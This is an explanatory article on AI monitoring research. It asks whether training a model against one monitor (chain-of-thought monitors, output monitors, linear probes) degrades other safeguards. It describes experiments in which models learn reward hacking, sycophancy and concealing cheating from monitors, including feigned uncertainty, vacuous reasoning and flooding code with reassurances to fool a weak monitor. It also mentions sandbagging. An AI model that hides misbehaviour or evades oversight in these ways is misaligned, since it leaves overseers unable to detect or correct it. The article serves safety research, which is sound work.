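# Does Training an AI Model Against One Monitor Weaken Its Other Safeguards?

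## Monitors, training pressure and how one safeguard can affect another

Large AI models now write so much text and take so many actions that people cannot check everything, so developers use monitors, which are automatic checks that flag misbehaviour. A monitor is often a second language model instructed to look for cheating, deception or sabotage. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that AI companies, third parties and governments already run monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Much of the research on monitors uses a mild and easily provoked form of misbehaviour called reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward in a way the developer did not intend. The usual example is code that passes only the tests the model knows about.

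When a monitor flags an action, a developer can block or investigate it. The developer can also train against the monitor, which means lowering the reward or changing the training data when the monitor flags something. This is meant to reduce misbehaviour, but the model may instead keep misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects, which researchers call obfuscation. A developer with several safeguards could then fall back on the others, but the training may have affected those too. Spillover is a change in one safeguard's readings caused by training pressure on something else. How often it happens and how severe it is are open empirical questions.

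### What the safeguards look at

An output monitor checks only the model's answers or actions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider this insufficient on its own, because a model might give a benign-looking answer based on misaligned reasoning, meaning reasoning aimed at something its developers would not want.

Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A CoT monitor reads this text, usually along with the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why the CoT should be informative in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. When developers reward a model only for its final answer, the reward does not directly depend on how the reasoning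 reads, so the CoT can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such intentions to appear in a model's written reasoning. First, a model has to write down intermediate steps on hard tasks, because a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current models) can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must output a word and read it back in. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, out of habit. The second reason is weaker, since training can presumably remove the habit with little loss of performance, and many reward hacks are simple enough to need no written reasoning.

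CoT monitors are widely used. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's Marcus Williams (2026) describes a system that covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor at the time of writing, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the coding agent saw and did, including its CoT. The more severe cases went to a human within 30 minutes. Williams also says that several monitors, some of them older models, review each record. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced similar monitoring for all outside use of the model that involves tools, as "an additional layer of protection". It also stressed the need for auditing methods that go beyond the CoT.

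One candidate is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. In the simplest kind of probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline, training finds one vector *w*. The probe scores a text of *n* tokens by averaging *w · x* over its *n* activation vectors *x*, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Kramár and colleagues report performance comparable to that of a language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Their work informed probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models, though those probes look for users who want help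 with cyberattacks, not for deceptive models.

Deception probes are less mature. In this literature, a lie detector is a probe or similar classifier trained to flag statements that the model represents as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They conclude that the method is promising for future monitoring but does not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence.

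Any of these, however it works, can serve as a held-out monitor, meaning one that the developer keeps out of training as an independent check. Similarly, a held-out evaluation is a test that the developer runs on the model without ever rewarding the model for passing.

### A reward with a penalty in it

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. To train against a monitor, the developer subtracts a penalty:

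*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> − *λ* · *P*<sub>monitor</sub>

Researchers at Aether Research used a reward of this form in *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on coding problems where *R*<sub>task</sub> was 1 if the code passed a public test and 0 otherwise. *P*<sub>monitor</sub> was the monitor's suspicion score, from 0 to 1, and *λ*, the weight of the penalty, was 1.0 in many of the runs. The model could see the test, so it could always pass by hardcoding the expected answer.

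In runs where the model stayed honest, its task score levelled off at around 60%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the monitor gives honest code a suspicion of zero. With *λ* = 1, honest work then gets an average reward of about 0.6. A hack with a suspicion of 0.9 gets 0.1, and one with a suspicion of 0.2 gets 0.8. Hacking gets more reward than honest work when its suspicion is below 0.4. If the developer halves *λ*, that threshold rises to 0.8, so even a hack that looks quite suspicious can get more reward than honest work.

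So a hack that the monitor misses scores higher than honesty, which scores higher than a hack that the monitor catches. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Which one the model learns depends a good deal on what it tries during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that occur. If the monitor is strong, successful evasions may be too rare for the model to learn them.

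According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025), OpenAI reported in 2025 that training against a CoT monitor can lead a model to suppress reasoning about unwanted behaviour while still engaging in it. OpenAI has since had a policy against grading CoTs directly, although its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that some training runs accidentally broke this policy.

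The Aether Research post distinguishes two ways a monitor can stop detecting hacks. The policy, meaning the model in training, has *evaded* a monitor if its hacks now receive lower suspicion scores than before. The monitor has *degraded* if it has become worse at distinguishing hacks from honest work. The post measures degradation with *d′*, the distance between the average suspicion scores of hacks and non-hacks, in standard deviations. (A more common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor gives a random hack a higher score than a random honest answer; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) Suppose hacks used to score 0.9, honest code scores 0.1, and the monitor flags anything above 0.5. If training lowers the hacks' scores to 0.4, the monitor misses them, but a threshold of 0.25 could still separate them from honest code. If hacks and honest code both drift to 0.4, no threshold can separate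 them.

### How pressure reaches a safeguard outside training

Korbak and colleagues call CoT monitorability fragile. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads. They list several developments that could reduce it. More reinforcement learning on outcomes alone may let the reasoning drift away from readable English. New architectures may let models reason in activations instead of words. Developers may supervise the CoT directly, for example to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. Pressure may also reach the CoT indirectly, from a reward that doesn't depend on it. They say nobody has a good understanding of what kinds and amounts of pressure a CoT can take before it degrades significantly.

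The indirect routes matter most for held-out monitors, and they do not apply only to the CoT. One route is through shared weights. The same network usually produces the reasoning and the answer, so an update that makes answers look better to a grader also changes the weights that produce the reasoning. Marks and colleagues, whose terms Schulz adopts, call this parametric spillover. Probes can also become outdated, because a probe learns its directions from the activations of an earlier version of the model, and training can shift the model's internal representations even if the model is not hiding anything.

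A model's CoT also influences its answer. A model that has written "I'll just hardcode the expected value" in its CoT is more likely to say something similar in its answer. If an output monitor penalises the answer, the highest-reward attempts will tend to be those in which the incriminating sentence never appeared in the CoT either, and reinforcement learning strengthens the whole attempt, including the reasoning. Marks and colleagues call this conditional spillover. A developer who uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer prevents spillover through shared weights, but the answer still depends on the reasoning, so penalising the answer can still change the reasoning if both models are in training.

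People's decisions can also create this pressure. A team might watch a CoT monitor throughout training without ever putting it in the reward, and patch the training environment whenever the monitor catches a reward hack. The hacks that remain in the next run are disproportionately those the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs, and Schulz extends the point to teams that choose training methods by the monitor's results or suppress the outputs it flags. Human raters can have a similar effect if they see the CoT while judging answers, because their preferences about reasoning may influence a reward model (a network that imitates human ratings) even though that model reads only the answers.

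Choosing between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training, raises the same problem. A developer who keeps the checkpoint that the monitor flags least is selecting both for behaving well and for hiding bad behaviour well. Selection can also help the developer, and Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. This requires a measure of monitorability that has not itself become less reliable.

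MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example in which discarding models that fail a test works better than penalising failure during training. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intended, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models trained by randomly chosen methods, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards every failure and keeps the first model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of an aligned model. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and the test is easy to get round, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because models that would have failed learn to pass without changing in any other way.

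The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott describes the 10% as an intuition about how training would go. Real developers also use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, rather than sampling at random, which makes selection somewhat more like optimisation. The benefit of selection also shrinks quickly under worse assumptions. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Selection seems to exert less pressure than a penalty, but still some. The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some signals are better held in reserve and others better used in training, which is a policy dispute that the arithmetic does not settle.

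Finally, two monitors may rely on the same evidence. If a CoT monitor also reads the answer, a misleading comment in the code may fool both it and an output monitor. The overlap can be harder to spot. In the Aether Research experiments, the researchers fed the text from the model in training through a frozen copy of the original model and probed the copy. This is useful in an experiment because it rules out stale representations as an explanation, but it also means the probes depended on the same text as the language-model monitors. A probe on the live model would also be exposed to changes in that model's activations. Whether two safeguards count as different depends on the information each receives, which can't be reliably judged from their names.

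### Three kinds of spread

To say that obfuscation "generalises" is ambiguous, because the hiding can spread in at least three directions.

A model that learns to conceal hacks in one set of coding problems, because a monitor penalises them, can also conceal misbehaviour in settings where no penalty applied. The same monitor then fails in more settings, including some its developer never thought of as part of training.

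The effect of training against one monitor can spread to other monitors of the same kind. To test this, a researcher trains a model against one language-model monitor and evaluates it with another, which might be a stronger model or the same monitor model that also reads the chain of thought. This is directly relevant to setups like OpenAI's, in which several language models review the same record.

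The effect of training against one monitor can also spread to a different kind of safeguard, for example from a monitor that reads the model's answers to one that reads its reasoning, or from a text monitor to a probe. For anyone who combines methods because their weaknesses seem unrelated, this is the most worrying kind of spread.

Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. A model that learns to hide its hacks with long, reassuring comments might fool every language model that reads its code, on every coding task, without affecting a deception probe on its activations. A probe can also fail because the model has changed since the probe was trained, even if the model is hiding nothing. Experiments also need a control run that trains on the task reward alone. Monitor scores can change as a model hacks more often and its style changes, even when no monitor is used in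 training, so only the change beyond that seen in the control run can be attributed to the monitor penalty.

### What a second layer is worth

Engineers have long argued for using several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) presents this argument with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. The paper is about methods for making models safe rather than monitors, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than having one protection.

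An example with two monitors is enough to show what training can do. The share of misbehaviour that gets past both is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Situation | First monitor misses | Second misses, out of the first's misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitors, before training | 10% | 10% | 1% |
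| Training defeats the first monitor only | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| The hiding also spills over to the second | 90% | 50% | 45% |

In the middle row, the second monitor works as well as it did before training, but nine times as much misbehaviour gets past the pair because training has made the first monitor much less effective. Spillover to the second monitor then multiplies the amount that gets through by five. A developer who measured both monitors before training and still assumed that only 1% of misbehaviour gets past them would be wrong by a factor of 45.

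Two monitors that are independent before training may not be independent after it. A footnote in the Aether Research post distinguishes two senses of "uncorrelated". In the first, one monitor may catch what the other misses. In the second, training on one monitor leaves the other intact. The first row of the table needs monitors that are uncorrelated in the first sense, and the step from the second row to the third happens when training on one monitor does not leave the other intact. A pair of monitors could have either property without the other.

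The multiplication also assumes that both monitors examine every case, but developers don't always connect them that way. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that saves money by running a probe on every input and a language model only when the probe is unsure. If the probe's score falls below a lower threshold, the cascade accepts the input without running the language model. The cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. This design is vulnerable to obfuscation, because a monitored model that learned to push the probe's score below the lower threshold would get past both monitors, however good the second one was.

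All these percentages are shares of the misbehaviour that occurs, and training against a monitor may well reduce how much occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its attempts before training and the pair of monitors misses 1% of that misbehaviour, so that 0.2% of all attempts are undetected misbehaviour. If the pair misses 9% after training, the model would have to misbehave in only about 2.2% of attempts to keep undetected misbehaviour at the same level. If the pair misses 45%, the rate would have to fall below 0.5%. The developer would struggle to confirm either rate, because measuring the remaining misbehaviour requires a monitor that still works.

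## Obfuscation carried to new tasks, and from the answer to the reasoning

Researchers found that cheating spreads from one task to another before anyone tested whether concealment does. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions in which an unhelpful or dishonest answer could earn the higher score. They used expert iteration, in which the model answers each question several times, the researchers fine-tune it on the highest-scoring answers, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds, the model cheated 2.6 times as often on four other sets it had not trained on. The increase was uneven, at 19 percentage points on one set and 1 point on another. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) later reported a similar spread in newer models, including Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning on harmless examples of cheating.

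Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that, after training, the model's scratchpad (a hidden chain of thought) contained more reasoning about what the user believed and how the answer would be evaluated. They suggest that this reasoning may be why the cheating spreads from task to task, since it is useful in all of them. If so, a CoT monitor should be good at catching cheating in new settings, at least until someone trains against it. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a CoT monitor and then tested the model on tasks outside the training.

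### Three tasks in training and a fourth held back

They used Qwen3-8B, the model from the Aether Research experiments, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions adapted from the 2024 datasets. Each prompt contained leaked information inside a labelled pair of tags, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a question) told the model to ignore it. Training rewarded the answer that the leak favoured.

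| Dataset | What the prompt leaks | Answer that counts as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing score | Incorrect grader scores for an exam question | The option the scores favour |
| Factual sycophancy | The user's belief about the question | The option that agrees with the user |
| Code selection | A narrow set of test cases | The incorrect function that passes them |
| World-affecting reward | A benefit to the user | The morally corrupt option that brings the benefit |
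| Medical sycophancy (testing only) | A false and dangerous medical belief | The option that agrees with the user |

Each run trained the model on three of the first four datasets. It also included 800 ordinary questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, to keep the training from distorting the model's other behaviour. The researchers then tested the model on the dataset left out and on the medical one. They rotated which of the four datasets they left out and repeated the training with four random seeds. Training never rewarded or penalised the model on the held-out questions, so any concealment there had to come from what it learned elsewhere.

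The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network called the critic to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic and compares the model's own attempts with one another, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. For each question the model makes *G* attempts with rewards *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>G</sub>. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

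*A*<sub>i</sub> = *R*<sub>i</sub> − (1/*G*) · Σ<sub>j</sub> *R*<sub>j</sub>

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The same advantage applies to every token of an attempt, in both the reasoning and the answer. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

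In the Mitrani experiment, the model earned a task reward for choosing the favoured answer and smaller formatting rewards, which covered the length of the CoT, the length of the summary and the tags around the answer. A language model acting as overseer imposed a penalty if the text it read revealed the cheating. In some runs the overseer read the CoT, and in the others it read only the summary, the user-facing explanation that follows the CoT.

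Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and revealing it brings a penalty of 1. Of four attempts at a question, two are honest and earn 0, one cheats openly and also earns 0, and one cheats without saying so and earns 1. The average reward is 0.25, so the silent attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Training moves the model towards silent cheating, and away from each honest attempt as much as from the open cheating. If the overseer reads only summaries, the same update can also make the model mention the leak less often in its CoT, through the conditional spillover described earlier.

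In this experiment, an honest answer to a leaked question earns no task reward, whereas honest work in the Aether Research coding experiments still earned about 0.6 on average. The experiment tests how far concealment generalises once a model has learned it. It can't show how often a penalty makes a model honest, because only hidden cheating earns a high reward.

### Cheating that the monitor stops flagging

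Mitrani and colleagues tracked two main quantities. The reward-hacking rate is how often the model gives the answer that the leak favours. The monitor detection rate is how often an overseer flags reward-hacking content, measured separately in the CoT and the summary. Obfuscation shows up only when the hacking rate is high and the detection rate is low. A low detection rate alone could mean that the model has stopped cheating, and a high hacking rate alone could come from a model that cheats openly and gets caught.

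Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure undetected cheating by multiplying the rate of cheating by the share of cheating responses that don't admit it. A model that cheats on 90% of questions and admits it in 5% of those cases has an undetected rate of 85.5%. A model that cheats on 5% of questions and never admits it has a rate of only 5%, though a monitor would flag almost nothing from either model.

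When the penalty applied to the CoT, the models cheated at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. They kept cheating on the held-out fourth dataset and the medical questions, and the same monitor's detection rate stayed near zero even though the models had not been trained against it on those tasks.

The runs that penalised only the summary showed the same pattern. In the plotted runs of Qwen3-4B, cheating on the held-out tasks rose during training while reasoning about it disappeared from the CoT, although the penalty never depended on the CoT's content. Concealment had spread both to new tasks and to text the overseer did not read.

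In one medical example, a user who believes in essential oils asks about treating a burn. The model had been penalised only for its summaries and had never trained on medical questions or on sycophancy. In its CoT, it expresses uncertainty about basic first aid for burns, then chooses essential oils over the medically correct answer. A reader would probably conclude that the model lacks medical knowledge and might add medical training data, which would not reduce its sycophancy.

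Mitrani and colleagues call this pattern feigned uncertainty. The uncertainty is feigned only if the model would give the right advice when the user expressed no belief, which is likely for such a basic question but would need to be measured separately. They also describe vacuous CoTs, whose sentences were only loosely related to the question, such as remarks on the grammar of the prompt. In a third pattern, the CoTs looked like normal engagement with the question but consistently arrived at the cheating answer without mentioning the leak. Vacuous CoTs are presumably the easiest to deal with, because a developer could flag reasoning that has little to do with the question. When the reasoning looks normal, a monitor would need to know the right answer to notice anything wrong.

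These results also complicate the explanation from 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo's cheating spread to new tasks along with visible reasoning about users and graders. In the Qwen models, cheating spread while such reasoning was disappearing from the CoT, so the cause of the spread does not have to be visible there.

The CoT was not entirely free of pressure in the summary runs, because the formatting rewards covered its length. That reward doesn't depend on whether the CoT mentions the leak, but it could help explain the vacuous reasoning. A model that can take its answer straight from the leak has little to work out, so if it also earns reward for writing a CoT of a certain length, it has to pad it.

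### How much weight the runs can bear

The post describes its plots of the held-out results for Qwen3-4B as the clearest examples from four runs. Choosing plots this way can make an erratic effect look reliable. If each run had a one-in-four chance of producing a striking plot by luck alone, at least one of four runs would produce one 68% of the time. The post gives no averages over all the seeds, so it shows that obfuscation can spread to new tasks but not how often it does. The paper version has the more cautious title, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*. The post's list of limitations likewise presents the results as a demonstration of a failure mode, with no estimate of how common it is in real training.

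The lack of a control run is, if anything, a bigger problem. The post reports no run that trained on the task reward without the penalty, and a high hacking rate with a low detection rate can arise without any penalty. Turpin and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for following cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, but did not penalise it for admitting that it had used the cue. Undetected cheating rose from about 9% of responses before training to 88% after it. The share of cue-driven answers that mentioned the cue changed little, from 8% to 11%, so the rise came from the model following cues nearly always after training, not from it mentioning them less often.

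Qwen3-8B has the same tendency without any training against a monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave it MMLU questions with hints, and the hints affected its answers more often than it reported.

In the Mitrani runs, reasoning about the cheating was present early in training and then disappeared, which a low starting point can't explain. But that might happen even without a penalty. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three larger models on flawed rewards alone, and a CoT monitor flagged only 18% of the resulting hacks on average. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

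The missing control matters less for the runs that penalised the CoT, because a penalty on a text is an obvious reason for that text to change. It matters much more for the runs that penalised the summary, which are meant to show that a penalty on one text altered another. If the CoT would have lost its mentions of the leak under the task reward alone, the summary penalty had no effect on it. Earlier work makes such an effect plausible. Mitrani and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which supervising only the output obfuscated the CoT on the training tasks, and they present their own result as an extension of it to new tasks. But without the control, their experiment can't show how much of the change came from the penalty.

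The two kinds of run also cannot serve as controls for each other, because both contain a penalty. The researchers made the penalty on the summary stricter, to imitate the stronger pressure that training on human feedback usually puts on final answers. A difference in the size of the effect therefore does not show that penalising one part of the output is safer than penalising the other.

The models might have learned only a shallow rule, such as never to mention whatever appears between those particular tags. To check this, Mitrani and colleagues tested the trained models on versions of the held-out tasks with the leaked information written into the question as ordinary prose. The obfuscation carried over, but less strongly. With Qwen3-8B and the penalty on the CoT, it appeared when the held-out dataset was code selection or revealing score. It did not generalise to factual sycophancy, and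 the post describes the result for world-affecting reward as diverging. The post concludes that obfuscation is not an artefact of the formatting, but two successes in four splits support only the weaker claim that formatting is not the whole explanation. Real leaks of information seldom come with labels, so the plain-prose versions are arguably the more relevant test.

These results come from one family of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the post leaves open whether larger models or other families behave the same way. Mitrani and colleagues conclude that keeping rewards off the CoT is necessary for monitorability but not sufficient, since developers routinely train on final answers. Evidence beyond this experiment supports the claim that it is necessary. The claim that it is not sufficient is reasonable as a warning, and these runs are enough reason for a developer to check the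 CoT after training on outputs. However, the runs are too few, and too selectively plotted, to estimate how much damage to expect.

### Cheating that needs no written reasoning

The remaining limitation is that the tasks are simple. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe their datasets as "fairly easy to execute", and used them partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not understand the more sophisticated ones they had built. To cheat on such a question, the model only has to choose the option that the leak favours, so it can leave the cheating out of its CoT and still cheat just as well. This might not be true of a plan to sabotage a large codebase over many steps, if the model has to work the plan out in writing.

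Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons's team attributed earlier failures of CoT monitoring to tasks where the model did not need the CoT and used it only to rationalise an answer it had already computed. They argued that the CoT became monitorable when it was necessary, and they found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability in their experiments. On this view, the Mitrani result would be weak evidence about the misbehaviour that developers fear most.

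Bürger and colleagues think the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning is too coarse, because a CoT can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the thing the monitor is looking for. They propose a scale:

- At Level 0, the model may not need the CoT to reach its answer.
- At Level 1, it needs the CoT to reach the answer, though perhaps not to process the property being monitored.
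- At Level 2, it cannot process that property separately from the CoT.
- At Level 3, it must devote some number *m* of consecutive steps mainly to that property.

To test Level 1 they gave Qwen3-8B a difficult diagnosis task, in which it had to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. They counted the CoT as necessary when the model, made to answer at once, gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. They then removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the success rate with the fact and *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

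*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% of the time without it, then *R* is 20%. This is a minimum, because the model may also have used the fact in answers it would have got right without it. If the CoT is monitorable, it should therefore show the model using the fact in at least a fifth of the correct responses. Another language model judged whether each CoT used the fact in its reasoning, and merely repeating it from the prompt did not count.

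The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. The model could not have reached these diagnoses without its written reasoning, so rationalisation after the fact can't explain the omission.

The influence might still have bypassed the CoT and entered only when the model chose its answer. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took CoTs written without the fact and froze them, along with the internal state the model had computed while writing them. They then added the fact to the prompt and measured how far the answer moved at the point where the model had settled on one. The shift was only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence ran through the computation that produced the CoT. This puts these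 failures at Level 2 or above. One possible explanation is that the model uses the fact implicitly. Normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and a model can apply the right range without explaining the choice.

This is quite different from hidden cheating. Bürger and colleagues studied harmless facts that a doctor's notes might also leave out, in models of at most 31 billion parameters that nobody had trained to conceal anything. Their result weakens the argument that necessary reasoning is safe to rely on, but it doesn't show that a penalty would teach a model to hide that kind of cheating. The most similar misbehaviour is a slight bias throughout a long piece of work, such as a model deliberately underperforming in a test of dangerous abilities.

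They also found that not all questions with hints belong at Level 0. On some MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B, the model in the Mitrani plots, gave the hinted answer only when it wrote a CoT first, and even then it under-reported the hint. The Mitrani experiment used different datasets, but the finding makes it less certain that the models in that experiment never needed their reasoning to cheat.

Bürger and colleagues still expect the CoT to become monitorable at Level 3 once *m* is large enough, provided that training has not put direct pressure on the CoT and the model has little control over what it writes there. They think Emmons and colleagues were very likely testing that level. Mitrani and colleagues say it remains unclear how obfuscation generalises when the dangerous behaviour depends on the reasoning. Answering this would require a version of their experiment in which the model needs many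 written steps to work out how to cheat on the held-out task.

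## Training against one kind of monitor and testing another

In the runs by Mitrani and colleagues, a language model judged both the text that carried the penalty and the text that did not. Their results therefore can't show whether training against a language-model monitor also harms a safeguard that works differently, such as a probe. Aether Research tested this by training Qwen3-8B against one monitor at a time and measuring how the others changed. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a deception probe worse at telling hacks from honest code, and training against a probe sometimes did the same to language-model monitors.

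### Six monitors for one coding task

The training environment, MBPP-Honeypot, is named after Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a public collection of short Python exercises. The reward combined credit for passing the visible test with a small penalty for length. A hardcoded answer is usually shorter than a real solution, so the penalty slightly increased the incentive to hack.

The researchers had many language models classify example hacks and chose two that did well but not perfectly. These were Anthropic's Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.9, and DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, with 0.99. Each served as two monitors, one that read only the answer and one that also read the CoT. Two linear probes brought the total to six monitors. One was a deception probe trained on material from outside the coding task, and the other was trained on human-written solutions and hacks for the same exercises. To get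 a probe's score, the researchers added a follow-up question about whether the model had been reward hacking and took the probe's final reading. They trained both probes on the original model and left them unchanged.

They repeated the training a few dozen times, including control runs with no monitor penalty. In some runs they halved *λ* or raised it gradually from 0 to 1, because a lighter penalty gave the model more chance to discover hacking. Their averages for evasion and degradation cover only runs in which the hacking rate passed 10% at some point, which is sensible because a monitor can't miss hacks that don't occur. The averages therefore describe what happens once hacking has taken hold, not the chance that a given training run ruins a probe.

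| Trained against | Do hacks look less suspicious to other monitors? | Do other monitors separate hacks from honest code less well than in the control runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak language model | Yes for the other version of the same monitor, slightly for the probes | Yes, the probes get worse |
| Strong language model | Rarely, because the model seldom fooled it | No, most get better |
| Probe | Sometimes for language models, with wide error bars | Yes, all four language-model monitors get clearly worse |

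In the control runs, most monitors also got slightly worse at separating hacks from honest code. The researchers attributed this decline to the model hacking more as training went on, and they subtracted the decline to get the comparisons in the last column.

As expected, evasion spreads between two versions of Haiku 3, since the same model is reading much the same text. The bottom row is more surprising, because training against one probe seemed to hurt the language-model monitors more than it hurt the other probe. The error bars are wide, though, and the researchers say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of the effects between probes and language models. The experiment's design may partly explain this result. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so a penalty from a probe was in effect a penalty on wording, which the language models also read. A model trained against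 a probe on its own activations could change those activations without changing its text, so this result might not hold for the kind of probe a developer would run.

For each pair of monitors, the researchers also estimated a slope, *β*, which is how many units the held-out monitor's suspicion of hacks falls when training lowers the suspicion of the monitor in the reward by one unit. The slope from the weak answer-only monitor to the outside-trained deception probe was about 0.11, so if the weak monitor's average suspicion falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the probe's falls from 0.80 to about 0.79. The slope from either strong monitor to the weak ones was 1 or more, so training that lowered deepseek-chat's suspicion lowered Haiku 3's at least as much.

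That last figure extrapolates far beyond the observed data. When a hack got past a strong monitor at all, it often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. Nobody observed a model that had thoroughly fooled deepseek-chat, so the slope can't be used to predict how well such a model would fool the other five monitors.

Monitors' suspicion scores moved together more than their ability to separate hacks from honest work did. If that pattern is real, held-out monitors are more likely to miss hacks because their scores have shifted than because they can no longer tell hacks from honest work. A developer could then fix many of them by choosing a new threshold after training. Choosing one requires reliably labelled examples of hacks and honest work from the trained model, which are easy to get from coding exercises with extra tests but harder to get for most of the misbehaviour that developers worry about.

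### A run in which everything looked suspicious

In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak monitor that reads both the CoT and the answer. The model began declaring its code perfect and excellent hundreds of times in a response. This fooled both versions of the weak monitor, and their suspicion of hacks fell to zero.

The strong monitors were not fooled, but they still got worse. The model wrote the same reassurances around code that was correct, and honest answers began to look suspicious. For the strong monitor that reads the CoT, *d′* fell from 3.75 to 1.25. If the scores for hacks and for honest code each follow a bell curve of the same width, *d′* converts to AUROC by

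AUROC = Φ(*d′* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The monitor therefore went from an AUROC of 0.996 to one of 0.81. Both probes ended at a *d′* of zero, an AUROC of 0.5, because they had come to rate hacks and honest code as equally suspicious. The researchers suggest that the model may by then have been thinking about reward hacking all the time, whether or not it was doing any.

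This is severe spillover, but the model had learned a way of writing that worked on Haiku 3 and happened to overwhelm whatever the probes detect, rather than a way to hide from them. A developer whose probe suddenly flags everything will notice that something is wrong and stop trusting it, but would get no such warning from a probe that flags nothing, because a well-behaved model produces the same reading.

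### Few runs and many pairs

With six monitors, there are 30 ways to pair one used in training with one held out. A few dozen runs, split among six monitors and a control, come to perhaps five runs each. The researchers report 90% intervals, so even if training against one monitor never affected another, about three of the 30 pairs would appear to show an effect. They caution readers against putting much confidence in any single pair. They also can't explain why the monitor used in the reward sometimes degraded less than the held-out ones.

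Results in this environment can vary so much between random seeds that an average over five runs is a poor predictor of the next run. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an adapted version of the same honeypot, with three seeds for each monitor. Under one monitor, with every other setting the same, the final share of hacks was 16%, 88% and 94% across the three seeds.

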